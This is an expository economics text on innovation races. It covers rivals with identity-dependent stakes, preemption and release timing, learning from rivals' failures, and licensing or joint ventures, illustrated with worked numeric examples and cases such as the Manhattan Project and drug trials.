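With three or more firms, a loser may care which rival wins. Economists call the gain or harm that depends on the winner's identity an *identity-dependent externality*. A small manufacturer might lose little if another small manufacturer got a patent, but go out of business if the market leader did.

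*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studied an extreme case. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles. The United States and Russia had no use for them but feared that another country might buy them. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons and received large payments. In 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid, $350 million for dismantling the weapons and a further $200 million. Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of debt.

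In their model, a seller can earn more by keeping a dangerous object than by selling it. Suppose one buyer would pay 30 for a weapon, and two other countries would each suffer a harm of 50 if that buyer got it. The seller tells the two countries that it will sell unless both pay. Each is willing to pay up to 50, so the seller can collect 100 without selling anything. A country cannot protect itself by refusing to negotiate, because it would still suffer the harm if the buyer got the weapon.

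If everyone knows everyone else's values, keeping the object is both best for the seller and efficient whenever each possible buyer would cause more total harm than the object is worth to that buyer. When buyers have private information, the seller may sell when it shouldn't or refuse a sale that would do more good than harm. The result also depends on the seller carrying out its threat if someone refuses to pay.

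Because of the same fears, a firm in a race can have a different prize spread against each rival. Klose and Kovenock (2012), in *Extremism Drives Out Moderation*, call this spread the firm's *reach*, the most it would pay to win rather than let that rival win.

### Leaving the race to a friendly rival

Suppose firms A and B both fear firm C. A and B would each gain 40 from winning and lose 60 if C won, but neither would be affected if the other won. C would gain 100 from winning and nothing otherwise. A's spread, the difference between its payoffs from winning and losing, is then 100 against C but 40 against B. These payoffs are adapted from an example by Klose and Kovenock.

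If the highest effort always wins, there is an equilibrium in which A spends nothing and B and C each choose an effort at random between 0 and 100. B and C each spend 50 on average and win half the time.

| | Average spending | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (stays out) | 0 | 0% | −30 |
| B (races) | 50 | 50% | −60 |
| C (feared) | 50 | 50% | 0 |

B spends everything it gains from resisting C, so it does no better than if it had surrendered. A gets half the protection for free. B would rather be in A's place, but if both stayed out, C would certainly win and A and B would each lose 60. In another equilibrium, both take part and each expects to lose 42. The payoffs don't determine whether one of the friendly firms will stay out, or which one.

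When luck matters more to the outcome, both friendly firms keep racing but spend less. In a lottery contest with the same payoffs, A and B each spend 15.4 and C spends 24.7, so C wins 44% of the time. If A and B minded losing to each other as much as losing to C, all three would spend 22.2 and C would win only a third of the time. C, the feared firm, benefits because A and B are each partly content to let the other win. American AI developers that would rather lose to one another than to a Chinese developer have payoffs of this kind.

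A firm that everyone would accept as the winner may also drop out. Suppose firms A and C would each be hurt more by the other's win than by B's. Both have more to lose than B, so they outspend it. Klose and Kovenock (2015), in *The all-pay auction with complete information and identity-dependent externalities*, show that when the highest effort always wins, B spends nothing and never wins, even though its victory would give the three firms the highest combined payoff before costs. B would have some chance in a lottery contest. The paper also finds that the usual equilibrium survives if it makes little difference to each firm which rival wins.

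Jehiel and Moldovanu's *Strategic Nonparticipation* (1996) describes a similar problem in the sale of a patent. Suppose the patent is worth 20 to C, and C's buying it would cost A and B 30 each, neither of which has any use for it. Either would pay slightly more than 20 to keep it from C, but each would rather the other paid. If both attend the auction, one of them has to buy a patent it will never use. But if A stays away and B attends, B has to buy it and A avoids the loss without paying.

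Suppose A and B decide separately whether to take part and, if both do, each has an even chance of being the one that pays. In the equilibrium where they behave alike, each stays out half the time. A quarter of the time, neither blocks C, although blocking it would cost 20 and save the two firms a total of 60.

Staying out helps a firm only if others believe that it won't come back. Jehiel and Moldovanu give the example of the 1992 battle for the mineral water company Perrier. The French food group BSN was competing with Italy's Agnelli family and seemed likely to lose. It proposed that the Swiss company Nestlé take control instead and sold Nestlé its own minority stake. Nestlé was a powerful competitor, but BSN's chief executive reportedly feared the Agnellis more. BSN could commit to staying out by selling its shares. A research firm that keeps its laboratory and staff cannot commit so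 easily, because it could soon start again.

### Why the Manhattan Project went on without a German rival

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, began as a race against a feared rival. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Franklin Roosevelt of a possible German bomb. For many of the scientists who had fled Europe, the main reason to start was the harm that would follow if Germany won the race.

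Britain also feared a German bomb but had little to fear from an American one. It began serious work before the United States, then moved much of its effort into the American project under an August 1943 agreement. Like firm A, it left most of the spending to a friendly rival, although it contributed scientists and research results.

The race was less close than the Americans thought. In 1942, the year the US Army took over the project, German officials decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb and left their scientists with a much smaller research programme. The Americans didn't know this, so it didn't affect their work. In November 1944 Alsos, an Allied intelligence mission, reached Strasbourg and found the papers of the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close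 to having one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted more proof, and Alsos kept searching until it had captured Germany's uranium and leading nuclear scientists in the spring of 1945.

If fear of Germany had been the only motive, work should have stopped once that fear was gone. The table shows how the result changes with the bomb's value for other purposes. It assumes that Germany had a success rate of 0.1 while it was racing, and it uses the same discount rate and research cost as the earlier memoryless race. The last row cuts the research cost by four-fifths, as if the project had already built most of what it needed. The figures are illustrative, not estimates of what the bomb was worth.

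| Value of the bomb, and harm from a German one | American success rate with a German rival | Success rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 0 in itself, harm of 400 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Worth 100 in itself, harm of 300 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Worth 100, harm of 300, research at a fifth of the cost | 0.92 | 0.31 |

In the first two rows the spread is 400, and the two projects would have looked nearly identical to an observer while Germany seemed to be racing. When the threat disappears, one stops and the other continues at about a third of its former pace. If the remaining work has also become much cheaper, a project that began at 0.35 slows only to 0.31.

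Both conditions applied by late 1944. The bomb had acquired other uses. In September, two months before Alsos reached Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that it might be used against Japan. Some officials were also thinking about the Soviet Union. The physicist Joseph Rotblat recalled Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat published this account four decades later, so it is weaker evidence than the agreement.

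Most of the project's roughly $2 billion cost went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the uranium and plutonium and were largely built by the end of 1944. Stopping then would have saved only a small part of the money, and the officials in charge had a reason to finish the bomb even without an enemy to use it on. In March 1945 James Byrnes, then director of war mobilization, warned Roosevelt that the project would face a harsh investigation if it spent $2 billion and failed.

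Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up trying to build one. When he asked colleagues why they stayed, the most common answer was that they wanted to know whether the bomb would work. Others hoped that it would shorten the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, and the laboratory tested its first bomb ten weeks later.

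## Choosing between finishing early and finishing well

In the races described so far, a firm finishes as soon as it succeeds. In many real races, a firm already has a product it could release and must decide whether to keep improving it. Further work makes the product better but gives a rival time to release first.

### How fear of a rival brings release forward

Suppose two firms are developing the same product. Releasing first after *t* years is worth 10*t* − *t*², and releasing second is worth 16. A firm with no rival would wait five years and earn 25. Beyond five years, the loss from delay would exceed the gain from higher quality.

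This plan fails when there is a rival. If one firm intends to release at five years, the other does better to release a day earlier and earn almost 25, instead of the 16 it would earn by releasing second. The first firm would then want to release a day before that, and so on. The release date stops moving earlier at two years, when being first is worth 20 − 4 = 16, the same as being second. Both firms earn 16, whereas they would have earned 25 and 16 if one had released at five years and the other had followed.

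Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) make the general argument in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*. With two firms, the threat of preemption makes profits equal, because each firm is willing to move earlier until going first has no advantage left. With more than two firms, profits need not be equal. They also find that two firms may both wait if going first gains them little. In the example, if releasing together after six years were worth 26 to each firm, neither would release first, since going first is worth at most 25.

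A better second prize also allows more development. If releasing second were worth 21 instead of 16, the firms would release at three years instead of two.

### When the later product wins

The second firm to release a product may earn more than the first if it uses the extra time to make a better one. *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, working paper 1993, article 1995) assumes that the technology keeps improving after the first release and that each firm can release only once.

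Suppose that releasing second is now worth 40 − 2*t*, where *t* is the date of the first release. At five years, going first is worth 25 and going second is worth 30. Each firm would rather go second, so neither hurries. One of them releases at five years, the best date for a firm that goes first, and the other follows later with a better product and a higher profit. Dutta and his co-authors call this a maturation equilibrium. One can predict whether two firms will race or wait by comparing the value of going first and going second on the date a firm would choose if it were sure of going first. If going first is worth more, the firms race.

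Firms are more likely to wait when buyers differ widely in how much they will pay for quality. The later firm can then sell to the demanding buyers and the earlier firm to the rest, with less pressure on either to cut prices. Hoppe-Wewetzer and Lehmann‐Grube (2001), in *Second‐Mover Advantages in Dynamic Quality Competition*, extend the model and find that firms race when improving quality is cheap and wait when it is expensive. The second firm's advantage grows as research becomes more costly.

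An incumbent can end up releasing first even though the replacement effect gives it a reason to wait. Suppose it earns 2 a year until either firm releases. Because of these profits, it would release at six years instead of five if it had to go first. The entrant would earn 25 by going first at five years, but 28 by letting the incumbent go first at six. The entrant can therefore show that it intends to be second by letting its own best date pass. The incumbent then has to go first, although it would have preferred to follow. If the incumbent's current profits were above 5 a year, it would wait so long that the entrant would rather go first.

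### Turning speed into quality

A firm that develops faster doesn't have to release earlier. Morris Cohen, Jehoshua Eliashberg and Teck-Hua Ho showed this in 1996 with a model of a firm that must trade a product's performance against its time to market.

Suppose the market will close in six years and a product's yearly profit equals its quality, which rises by 10 with each year of development. Releasing after *t* years earns a total of 10*t* × (6 − *t*), which is highest at three years. If quality rises by 20 a year instead, it is still best to release after three years, and the product is twice as good.

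A faster firm does release earlier if buyers pay only for quality above that of a product already on sale. If that product has a quality of 20, the slower firm releases after four years with a quality of 40. The faster firm could match that in two years, but it does better by waiting three and a half years and releasing at a quality of 70. In the model of Cohen and his co-authors, a faster firm always releases a better product, but not always an earlier one. They also warn that trying to break even as soon as possible can reduce total profit. But their model takes the rival's product as given, so it leaves out the fear of preemption.

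Early handheld computers are the standard example of releasing too soon. Apple launched its Newton MessagePad in 1993 with handwriting recognition so unreliable that it became a joke. Palm's smaller, cheaper Pilot followed in 1996, and its users learned a simplified alphabet that it could read reliably. The Pilot sold well, and Apple dropped the Newton in 1998. Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao studied the industry in a 1997 article, *Too Little, Too Early*. This sequence of events fits the argument for waiting, but Palm also had three more years of progress in components and could learn from Apple's mistakes, so the case can't show how much Apple would have gained by waiting.

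### When firms keep their progress secret

In the first example, each firm knows exactly when its rival could release. Firms usually hide unfinished work, and Hopenhayn and Squintani show that this leads them to develop their innovations for longer, on average, than they would if progress were public. Each firm would then try to release just before the other, as in the example. A firm that can't see its rival's progress faces only some risk of losing at any moment. It releases once its results are good enough, and it lowers that standard over time as it grows more worried about its rival.

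The risk can be expressed as a hazard rate. In the first example, waiting raises the value of going first by 10 − 2*t* a year. If the rival releases at a rate of *h* a year, waiting also risks losing the difference between going first and going second. The firm should release when the two are equal, at

10 − 2*t* = *h*(10*t* − *t*² − 16).

| Rival's hazard rate per year | Best release date | Value if still first |
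|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 years | 25.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 years | 24.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 years | 22.4 |
| 2 | 2.5 years | 18.5 |

A small risk that the rival will release soon barely changes how long the firm waits. Even when the rival is likely to release within months, the firm waits slightly more than two years. It would wait two years if the rival could respond to its every move.

*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) applies similar reasoning to scientists. Each scientist has an idea at a random moment, keeps it secret and decides how long to develop it, without knowing whether anyone else has had it. As ideas become more frequent, researchers spend less time on each. A rise in the number of patents may therefore reflect a fiercer race rather than more productive research.

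The researcher who has ideas more often, or gains more from developing them, waits longer before publishing. A researcher whose rival rarely has ideas is less likely to lose priority by waiting.

News of a rival can abruptly end a delay in publishing. In 1856 a paper by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace alerted Charles Darwin to the risk of losing priority for his theory of evolution. Darwin was torn between publishing a summary and finishing a complete account. He decided on a short sketch only in 1858, when a parcel from Wallace showed that they had reached the same idea. Their papers were read together at the Linnean Society in London that July.

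### What rushing costs

*Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016) fits a model of repeated patent races to American seed breeding in the late 1980s. It estimates that the best research time for society was 43% longer than the time firms took. Weakening patents until the industry could support only two competing firms instead of four would raise welfare by 46%. If the number of firms stayed the same, weaker patents would raise it by only 5%, so most of the gain comes from having fewer rivals. These figures depend on how quickly a seed's value grows during research, which Hopenhayn and Squintani had to infer.

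The best direct measurements come from structural biology, where a team that finishes second loses some, but not all, of the credit. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied 20,434 proteins whose structures were new to the Protein Data Bank. The archive scores each structure on the sharpness of the experimental data, how well the proposed shape fits data held back for checking, and how many parts of the protein bend at implausible angles. It also records when the team collected its data and when it deposited the structure.

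Hill and Stein identified contested proteins as in *Scooped!*, by looking for teams whose work overlapped. This method misses races that scientists feared but that never happened. They expected the most promising proteins to draw the most competition, so they also predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using only what was known beforehand, such as the species and the number of earlier papers about the protein.

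Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of promise with those at the 10th. The promising ones were about 60% more likely to be contested (roughly 10% against 6%). Teams finished them two and a half months sooner, on projects that usually take 1.8 years, but the quality of their work was 0.7 standard deviations lower. Quality was still lower for promising proteins when they compared projects led by the same scientist, but the difference in time was no longer statistically significant.

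Promising proteins might simply be harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size reduced the quality gap by only about 10%, but size is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore looked at publicly funded groups whose mission was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, against 83% for other teams, so they had less reason to race. They spent slightly longer on promising proteins than on others. The quality of their structures also fell as proteins became more promising, but less steeply than for other teams. If that decline reflects difficulty alone, competition lowers quality by the remaining 0.4 standard deviations and shortens projects by more than four months. The effect on quality would be larger if these groups were also racing a little.

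In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with preliminary results. Those told a rival was very likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those told a rival was unlikely. The group facing a likely rival planned only 3.4% fewer quality checks. Researchers in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers. Scientists may be reluctant to admit they would skip checks, or much of the time saved may come from doing the same work faster.

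A rough structure may be enough to show what a protein does, but designing a drug usually requires a sharper one. About 35% of the structures from ordinary teams fell short of a suggested sharpness threshold.

Later teams usually have to start again to improve a rough structure. Hill and Stein give the example of a scientist who could produce a good structure in a year or a rougher one in six months. If that scientist rushes, someone else must spend a full year to reach the better result, so the field spends a year and a half on work that could have taken a year. A rushed survey of bird proteins would do less harm, because the next researcher could add the missing species.

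Repeat work eventually closed about three-quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average. At $80,000 to $160,000 per structure, they estimate that repeat work since 1971 has cost about $1.5 billion to $3.3 billion counting only repeats that improved quality, and up to $8.8 billion counting all repeats. Even the lower range may be too high, since some teams would have repeated the work without a race.

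### What a cushion of time is worth

If a leader knows its rival cannot release before a certain date, it can keep improving its product until just before then. The table shows the first example again, in which going second is worth 16.

| Earliest date the rival can release | Leader's release date | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 years | 16 |
| 3 years | Just before 3 years | 21 |
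| 4 years | Just before 4 years | 24 |
| 5 years or later | 5 years | 25 |

The leader gains 5 if the rival's earliest release date moves from two years to three, 3 more if it moves to four, and only 1 more if it moves to five. If the rival cannot release before seven years, the leader's best date is five. Waiting until six would still make it first and would lose it only 1, so an AI developer in this position could spend a year on safety testing and lose little. If the rival could release at three years, a one-year delay from the leader's best date would lose it 5, because it would come second.

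Extra time helps a leader only if it knows it has that time. Secrecy may hide how weak or strong the follower is, and a leader that overestimates the threat will release too early. The structural biologists who overestimated their risk of being scooped had more time than they realized.

Structural biologists once deliberately gave one another time to finish their work without competition. Growing a crystal of the protein was the most uncertain step in working out its structure. A team that announced it had crystals could usually expect others to leave that protein alone, so it didn't have to rush the rest. Teams still competed to grow crystals, where extra attempts made success more likely, but not over the later work, where extra time improved the result. The custom became too difficult to enforce as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, and structural biologists now keep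 their projects secret.

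## Allowing for doubt about whether the goal can be reached

A firm that has searched for two years without success may have been unlucky, or its goal may be unreachable. The memoryless race model leaves out the second possibility. When firms are unsure the goal can be reached, each year of failure gives them more reason to stop.

### How failure lowers belief

Suppose two firms think there is a 50% chance that a goal is feasible. If it is, each firm reaches it at a rate of 0.5 a year. If it isn't, nobody ever will. Two firms working for two years would both fail with a probability of e^(−2), or 13.5%, if the goal were feasible, and with certainty if it were not. After two years of failure, the chance that the goal is feasible is therefore

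(0.5 × 0.135) / (0.5 × 0.135 + 0.5 × 1) = 12%.

If only one firm had tried and failed, the chance would be 27%.

If the prize is 100, research costs 10 a year, and the success rate is 0.5 a year when the goal can be reached, a firm should stop when its belief that the goal can be reached falls to 20%. At that level, the expected gain from research is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 a year, which equals the cost. The firm's belief falls to 20% sooner when more firms are failing.

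| Firms in the race | Belief after six months of failure | When they stop |
|---|---|---|
| One | 44% | 2.8 years |
| Two | 38% | 1.4 years |
| Four | 27% | 0.7 years |

In each row, the firms do the same total amount of research before giving up, so the chance that one of them succeeds is always 37.5%. Extra rivals bring the discovery forward but don't make it more likely.

Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, let firms vary their effort as well as quit. As time passes without success, the firms grow more pessimistic, cut their research and may leave. For a given belief, firms tend to work harder when there are more of them. But the number of firms also affects how fast beliefs change, so Malueg and Tsutsui cannot say in general whether a firm with many rivals does more or less research at a given date.

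### When a rival's success is encouraging

A rival's progress can restore a firm's belief that the goal can be reached. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, studies a race in which a firm that sees its rival complete an intermediate stage learns that it is now behind, but also that the project may be easier than it feared.

Suppose the race has two steps and the firms doubt only whether the first is feasible. Each firm completes a feasible step at a rate of 0.5 a year, and neither ever quits. The table shows a firm's chance of winning just before and just after its rival completes the first step.

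| Belief before the rival's success | Chance of winning before | Chance of winning after |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 25% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 12% | 6% | 25% |

A confident firm loses almost half its chance of winning. A firm that had nearly given up becomes four times as likely to win even though it has fallen behind, so it may speed up. In Grossman and Shapiro's race, where nobody doubts that the steps are feasible, a firm that falls behind usually slows down. Choi also offers a possible explanation for *innovation shelving*, in which a firm leaves a finished innovation unused.

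In Choi's model, firms cannot hide an intermediate success. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, let firms choose whether to disclose one, and find that a firm discloses an early success but keeps a later one secret. Suppose the first step is worth 40 to whoever claims it and the second is worth 60, and disclosure lets both firms work on the second. If a firm succeeds just before its unsuccessful rival is due to give up, it can expect 70 from disclosing (40 plus an even chance of 60), but it gets 100 if it waits until the rival has gone. Early in the race, the firm discloses because the rival's exit is too far off and the rival might succeed too and claim half of the 40. A follower therefore gets the encouragement Choi describes only early in the race.

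### When a rival's exit is bad news

In races where firms know the goal can be reached, a firm gains when its rival quits. Moscarini and Squintani (2010), in *Competitive experimentation with private information*, show that a rival's exit can also be bad news about the project. Each firm in their model has private evidence about the project and can see only whether its rival is still working. Each firm assumes that a rival with poor evidence would have left, so the rival's presence encourages it.

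Suppose both firms in the first example have also run a private test.

| Test result | Chance if the goal is feasible | Chance if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 50% |
| Middling | 30% | 30% |
| Strong | 50% | 20% |

Both firms get middling results. Firm B will quit when its belief that the goal can be reached falls to 40%, while firm A, which has lower costs, will continue until its belief falls to 35%. After ten and a half months of failure, each firm's belief is 40%, because each assumes that a rival with a weak result would already have quit. B now quits. A infers that B's result was only middling, since a firm with a strong result would have stayed, and A's belief drops to 29%. A quits immediately and wishes it had done so earlier.

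If the firms had shared their test results at the start, B would have left after five months and A after ten. Instead they leave together, after about 40% more research in total. Moscarini and Squintani call this the *survivor's curse*. A firm can also make the opposite mistake of leaving too soon, which it realizes when it sees its rival carry on.

They suggest that when firms with very different costs abandon a line of research at almost the same time, an observer can infer that the firms had private information. Their example is the "fifth-generation" computer, which teams in Japan, the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe pursued from the mid-1980s and abandoned in the early 1990s. The example is weak because the few machines the teams built failed commercially, and every team could see that without knowing its rivals' private results.

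A leader whose follower quits should ask whether the follower ran out of money or stopped believing the project could succeed. The leader can safely treat the exit as good news only if the follower ran out of money.

### Dead ends that firms keep to themselves

In *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013), two firms start on a risky project and can switch to a safe one that is worth less. If a firm finds that the risky project is a dead end, it switches without telling its rival. The rival keeps working on the risky project, so the firm has the safe one to itself for longer.

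A firm that hears nothing from its rival can't tell whether the rival is still searching or has already found a dead end. In an example from Akcigit and Liu, with figures loosely based on the drug industry, the risky project starts with a 17% chance of being good. After three years without news, the slower firm puts that chance at about 6% and moves to the safe project.

| | Firms hide dead ends | Firms share them |
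|---|---|---|
| Research on risky projects per successful drug | 14.9 firm-years | 11 firm-years |
| Research cost per successful drug | $499 million | $382 million |

Hiding dead ends lowers the firms' combined value by 12%, even if the safe project returns only $1 more than it costs. This result depends on a firm having nothing to gain from disclosure, so that even $1 keeps it silent. A small reward for disclosing would change the firm's choice.

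Akcigit and Liu calculate how large the reward for news of a dead end would have to be. If the safe project returned $10 million more than its cost, it would be enough for the faster firm to pay $4.7 million and the slower firm to pay $1.8 million. Together, the firms would gain $22 million. The scheme needs a mediator and proof that the path is a dead end, and Akcigit and Liu don't claim that the scheme is practical.

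### What a contest organizer should reveal

The organizer of an innovation contest can decide what contestants learn about each other. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, study an organizer who gains nothing from a second success. They find that a different design sometimes works better than the obvious one, which gives the whole prize to the first contestant to succeed and announces the success at once.

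The table uses the first example again, with two contestants, a prize of 100 and research costs of 10 a year.

| Who gets the prize | When the organizer announces a success | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The first to succeed | Immediately | 37.5% |
| The first to succeed | At the end | 34% |
| Everyone who succeeds, in equal shares | At the end | 42% |

Under the first design, both contestants give up after 1.4 years, when their belief that the goal is feasible falls to 20%. Under the last design, neither knows at that point whether the other has succeeded. If the other has failed too, one more month of work is just worth its cost. If the other has succeeded, the goal is certainly feasible and half the prize is still available, so the month is worth more than its cost. Both therefore keep working, for 1.8 years in all.

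Hiding successes and sharing the prize work only in combination. If the organizer hides successes but gives the whole prize to the first contestant to succeed, contestants worry that somebody has already won it. If the organizer shares the prize but announces successes, the extra effort comes after somebody has succeeded, when the organizer no longer needs it.

With two contestants, the hidden, shared contest is better only if a contestant who knew that the goal was feasible would keep working for half the prize. Here, half the prize is worth 25 a year to such a contestant, well above the research cost of 10 a year. If research cost 30 a year and contestants initially believed the goal was 80% likely to be feasible, the ordinary contest would succeed 50% of the time and the hidden, shared one 45%.

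With more contestants, the organizer should stay silent until so many have succeeded that another share would no longer be worth pursuing. In the example, the organizer would announce the fifth success. Successful contestants have no reason to reveal their success earlier, because rivals who knew the goal was feasible would work harder and reduce the share left for those who had already succeeded. *Designing Dynamic Contests* adds that organizers can use intermediate awards, like those in Netflix's contest, to control what contestants learn about each other's progress.

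### How drug companies react to a rival's failure

*Trials and Terminations* (Krieger 2021) measures how firms respond when a competitor abandons a drug. It covers 10,639 projects between 1997 and 2014, each a drug in phase II trials for a particular disease. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Companies generally announce when they end a project, so their rivals soon find out.

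Krieger measured how often firms ended their own projects in the two quarters after such news. The comparison projects were for the same disease and had spent as long in phase II, but had no recent news of that kind. Two drugs share a mechanism if they act on the same biological target in the same way.

| The rival's abandoned drug | Change in the firm's rate of ending its own project |
|---|---|
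| Same disease, same mechanism | +109% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | +17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No significant change |

A rival's failure leaves more of the market to the remaining firms, but it also casts doubt on whether their method works. On average, the doubt had the larger effect on whether firms continued. When the failed rival had used a different mechanism, the remaining firms became more likely to continue only if they had few competitors to begin with.

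After the cancer drug epacadostat failed in 2018, NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same target, citing the competitor's result. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of its own version, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

The effect is relatively large but small in absolute terms. Firms end about 1.2% of phase II projects in an average quarter, so even after the closest kind of failure, about 95% of projects survive the next six months. Two similar drugs might also fail for the same reason without either firm learning from the other. But firms did not end projects at a higher rate before the rival's announcement, and the jump after the closest failures came within six months. Krieger's further checks also point to learning.

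Leaders, which had entered phase II before the failed rival, responded to its failure at least as strongly as followers. But firms already in phase III showed no reaction to phase II failures. A firm seems to discount a rival's bad news only once it has substantial results of its own.

Krieger estimates that learning from competitors saved 1,683 quarters of phase II trials and redirected more than $2 billion of research spending. These savings come from failures that firms made public, so we can't infer from them how many failures remain hidden. Firms with many rivals using the same mechanism also abandoned more of their projects overall. One explanation is that they were willing to start weaker projects because they might soon learn from a rival's trial whether to stop.

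### What a leader gives away by succeeding

A leader that shows an intermediate result can bring a discouraged rival back into the race. In the two-step example, with a prize of 100 and research costs of 10 a year, a rival whose belief has fallen to 12% will have stopped work. If the leader has secretly completed the first step, it can finish alone, and its position is worth 80. If it announces the result, the rival learns that the first step is feasible and starts again, because the rival's position is now worth 10. The leader's chance of winning falls from 100% to 75%, and the value of its position falls to 60.

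A leader can benefit from announcing that it has completed the first step if its rival never doubted that the step was feasible. Suppose research costs 20 a year. The rival keeps working as long as it thinks the firms are level, but once it learns that it is a step behind, it expects to lose 5 by continuing, so it quits. A leader deciding whether to announce therefore needs to know what its rival believes and whether the rival could still make a profit from behind.

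Followers may also respond to a rival's progress when it is a poor guide to their own chances. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a study of drug development in which a rival's early progress made firms more likely to choose a similar project but no more likely to succeed with it. Only a rival's successful completion of phase II was linked to a higher chance of success.

A leader's success helps followers more if they can copy the result as well as be encouraged by it. *Experimentation, Patents, and Innovation* (Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar, 2008) models firms that can either try their own project or wait and copy a success. Suppose each of two firms has a project with a 30% chance of success, and a successful project is worth 100 to one firm or 60 to each of two. The firm that goes first earns 18 on average, because the other copies any success. The firm that waits earns 39, since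 it can still try its own project if the first one fails. Both would rather wait, so research starts late unless a copier has to pay the innovator.

A leader that has to show its result can still try to keep its method secret. Krieger found that firms reacted strongly to news of failures involving their own mechanism and hardly at all to news of failures involving a different one. Krieger did not study successes, but if the same holds for them, a follower that cannot tell how the leader succeeded will learn less about whether its own approach will work.

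## Ending the race by licence, joint venture or purchase

A leader can sell its result to the follower instead of hiding how it succeeded. It can also buy the follower and either close the follower's laboratory or keep it running. Katz and Ordover (1990), in *R&D Cooperation and Competition*, call the sale of finished research *ex post* cooperation, because it happens after the research is done. In a *research joint venture*, rivals agree beforehand to do part of their research together and share the results.

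A deal can make both firms better off whenever it raises their combined profit, since one firm can pay the other.

### What a deal is worth once one firm leads

Grossman and Shapiro compare these deals in their two-step race. In the earlier example, with a prize of 100, the leader's position is worth 44.5 and the follower's is worth 1.5, which add up to 46.1 before rounding.

| | Effort in each laboratory | Average wait for the discovery | Combined value |
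|---|---|---|---|
| The firms race on | 27.7 and 12.6, or 36.7 each after a tie | 5.8 years | 46.1 |
| The follower's laboratory closes | 24.6 | 8.1 years | 50.7 |
| The leader licenses its result | 36.7 each | 2.7 years | 53.3 |
| One owner runs both laboratories | 20.0 each | 5.0 years | 60.0 |

A licence lets the follower skip the first step, which puts the firms level at once. The leader's position loses about 18 in value and the follower's gains about 25, so any fee between those figures leaves both better off. But once level, the firms spend heavily, a combined 14.4 a year.

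A single owner spends only 5.0 a year on the same two laboratories, because they no longer compete to finish first. It keeps both open because running two laboratories at a moderate pace costs less than running one at a fast pace. No other arrangement can give the firms a higher combined value, since a single owner could always copy the efforts the firms would choose under it. Grossman and Shapiro leave single ownership out of their main comparison because they assume that firms cannot trade the people and equipment that make up a laboratory.

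### When the order changes

The other three arrangements change places when the prize or the firms' patience changes.

| | Race on | Close the follower | License | One owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 46.1 | 50.7 | 53.3 | 60.0 |
| No discounting | 61.4 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 80.0 |
| Prize of 500 | 322.6 | 375.8 | 320.0 | 407.5 |
| Prize of 60 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 26.7 | 28.8 |

Firms that don't discount the future lose nothing by waiting, so a second laboratory doesn't add to their combined value, and closing it avoids the expense of competing. In this example, closing the second laboratory is better than licensing at any discount rate below about 3.5% a year.

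With a prize of 500, each firm exerts an effort of 170 when the two are tied. A licence makes a tie certain, whereas if the firms race on, the leader may finish before the follower catches up, so racing on is slightly better than licensing.

When the prize is 60, the leader can gain by licensing its result to the follower, even though the follower has already quit. The firms discount the future heavily enough that a second laboratory is worth the extra competition. Without discounting, the same licence would reduce their combined value from 40 to 33.8.

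In Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, licensing was most likely to be profitable when the discount rate was high, the prize was small or costs rose steeply with the success rate. Closing the follower's laboratory was usually better than continuing the race, except when the discount rate was high or costs rose steeply.

These totals include only the firms' profits. If buyers would also benefit from the discovery, closing the laboratory harms them too, because they wait 8.1 years for it instead of 2.7.

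### Deals made before anyone leads

Firms can also agree on rules at the start of the race. The table returns to the original example, with a prize of 100.

| | Each laboratory's effort on the first step | Combined value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary race | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| Patent on the intermediate result | 20.2 | 20.5 |
| Joint venture for the first step | 14.8 | 23.8 |
| One owner throughout | 15.6 | 28.8 |

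A patent on the intermediate result forces the loser of the first step to leave. This has the same effect as closing the follower's laboratory, but the winner pays nothing, so both firms try harder to complete the first step. Both still gain overall in this case, but Grossman and Shapiro found others in which the extra effort at the start cost more than the firms later saved.

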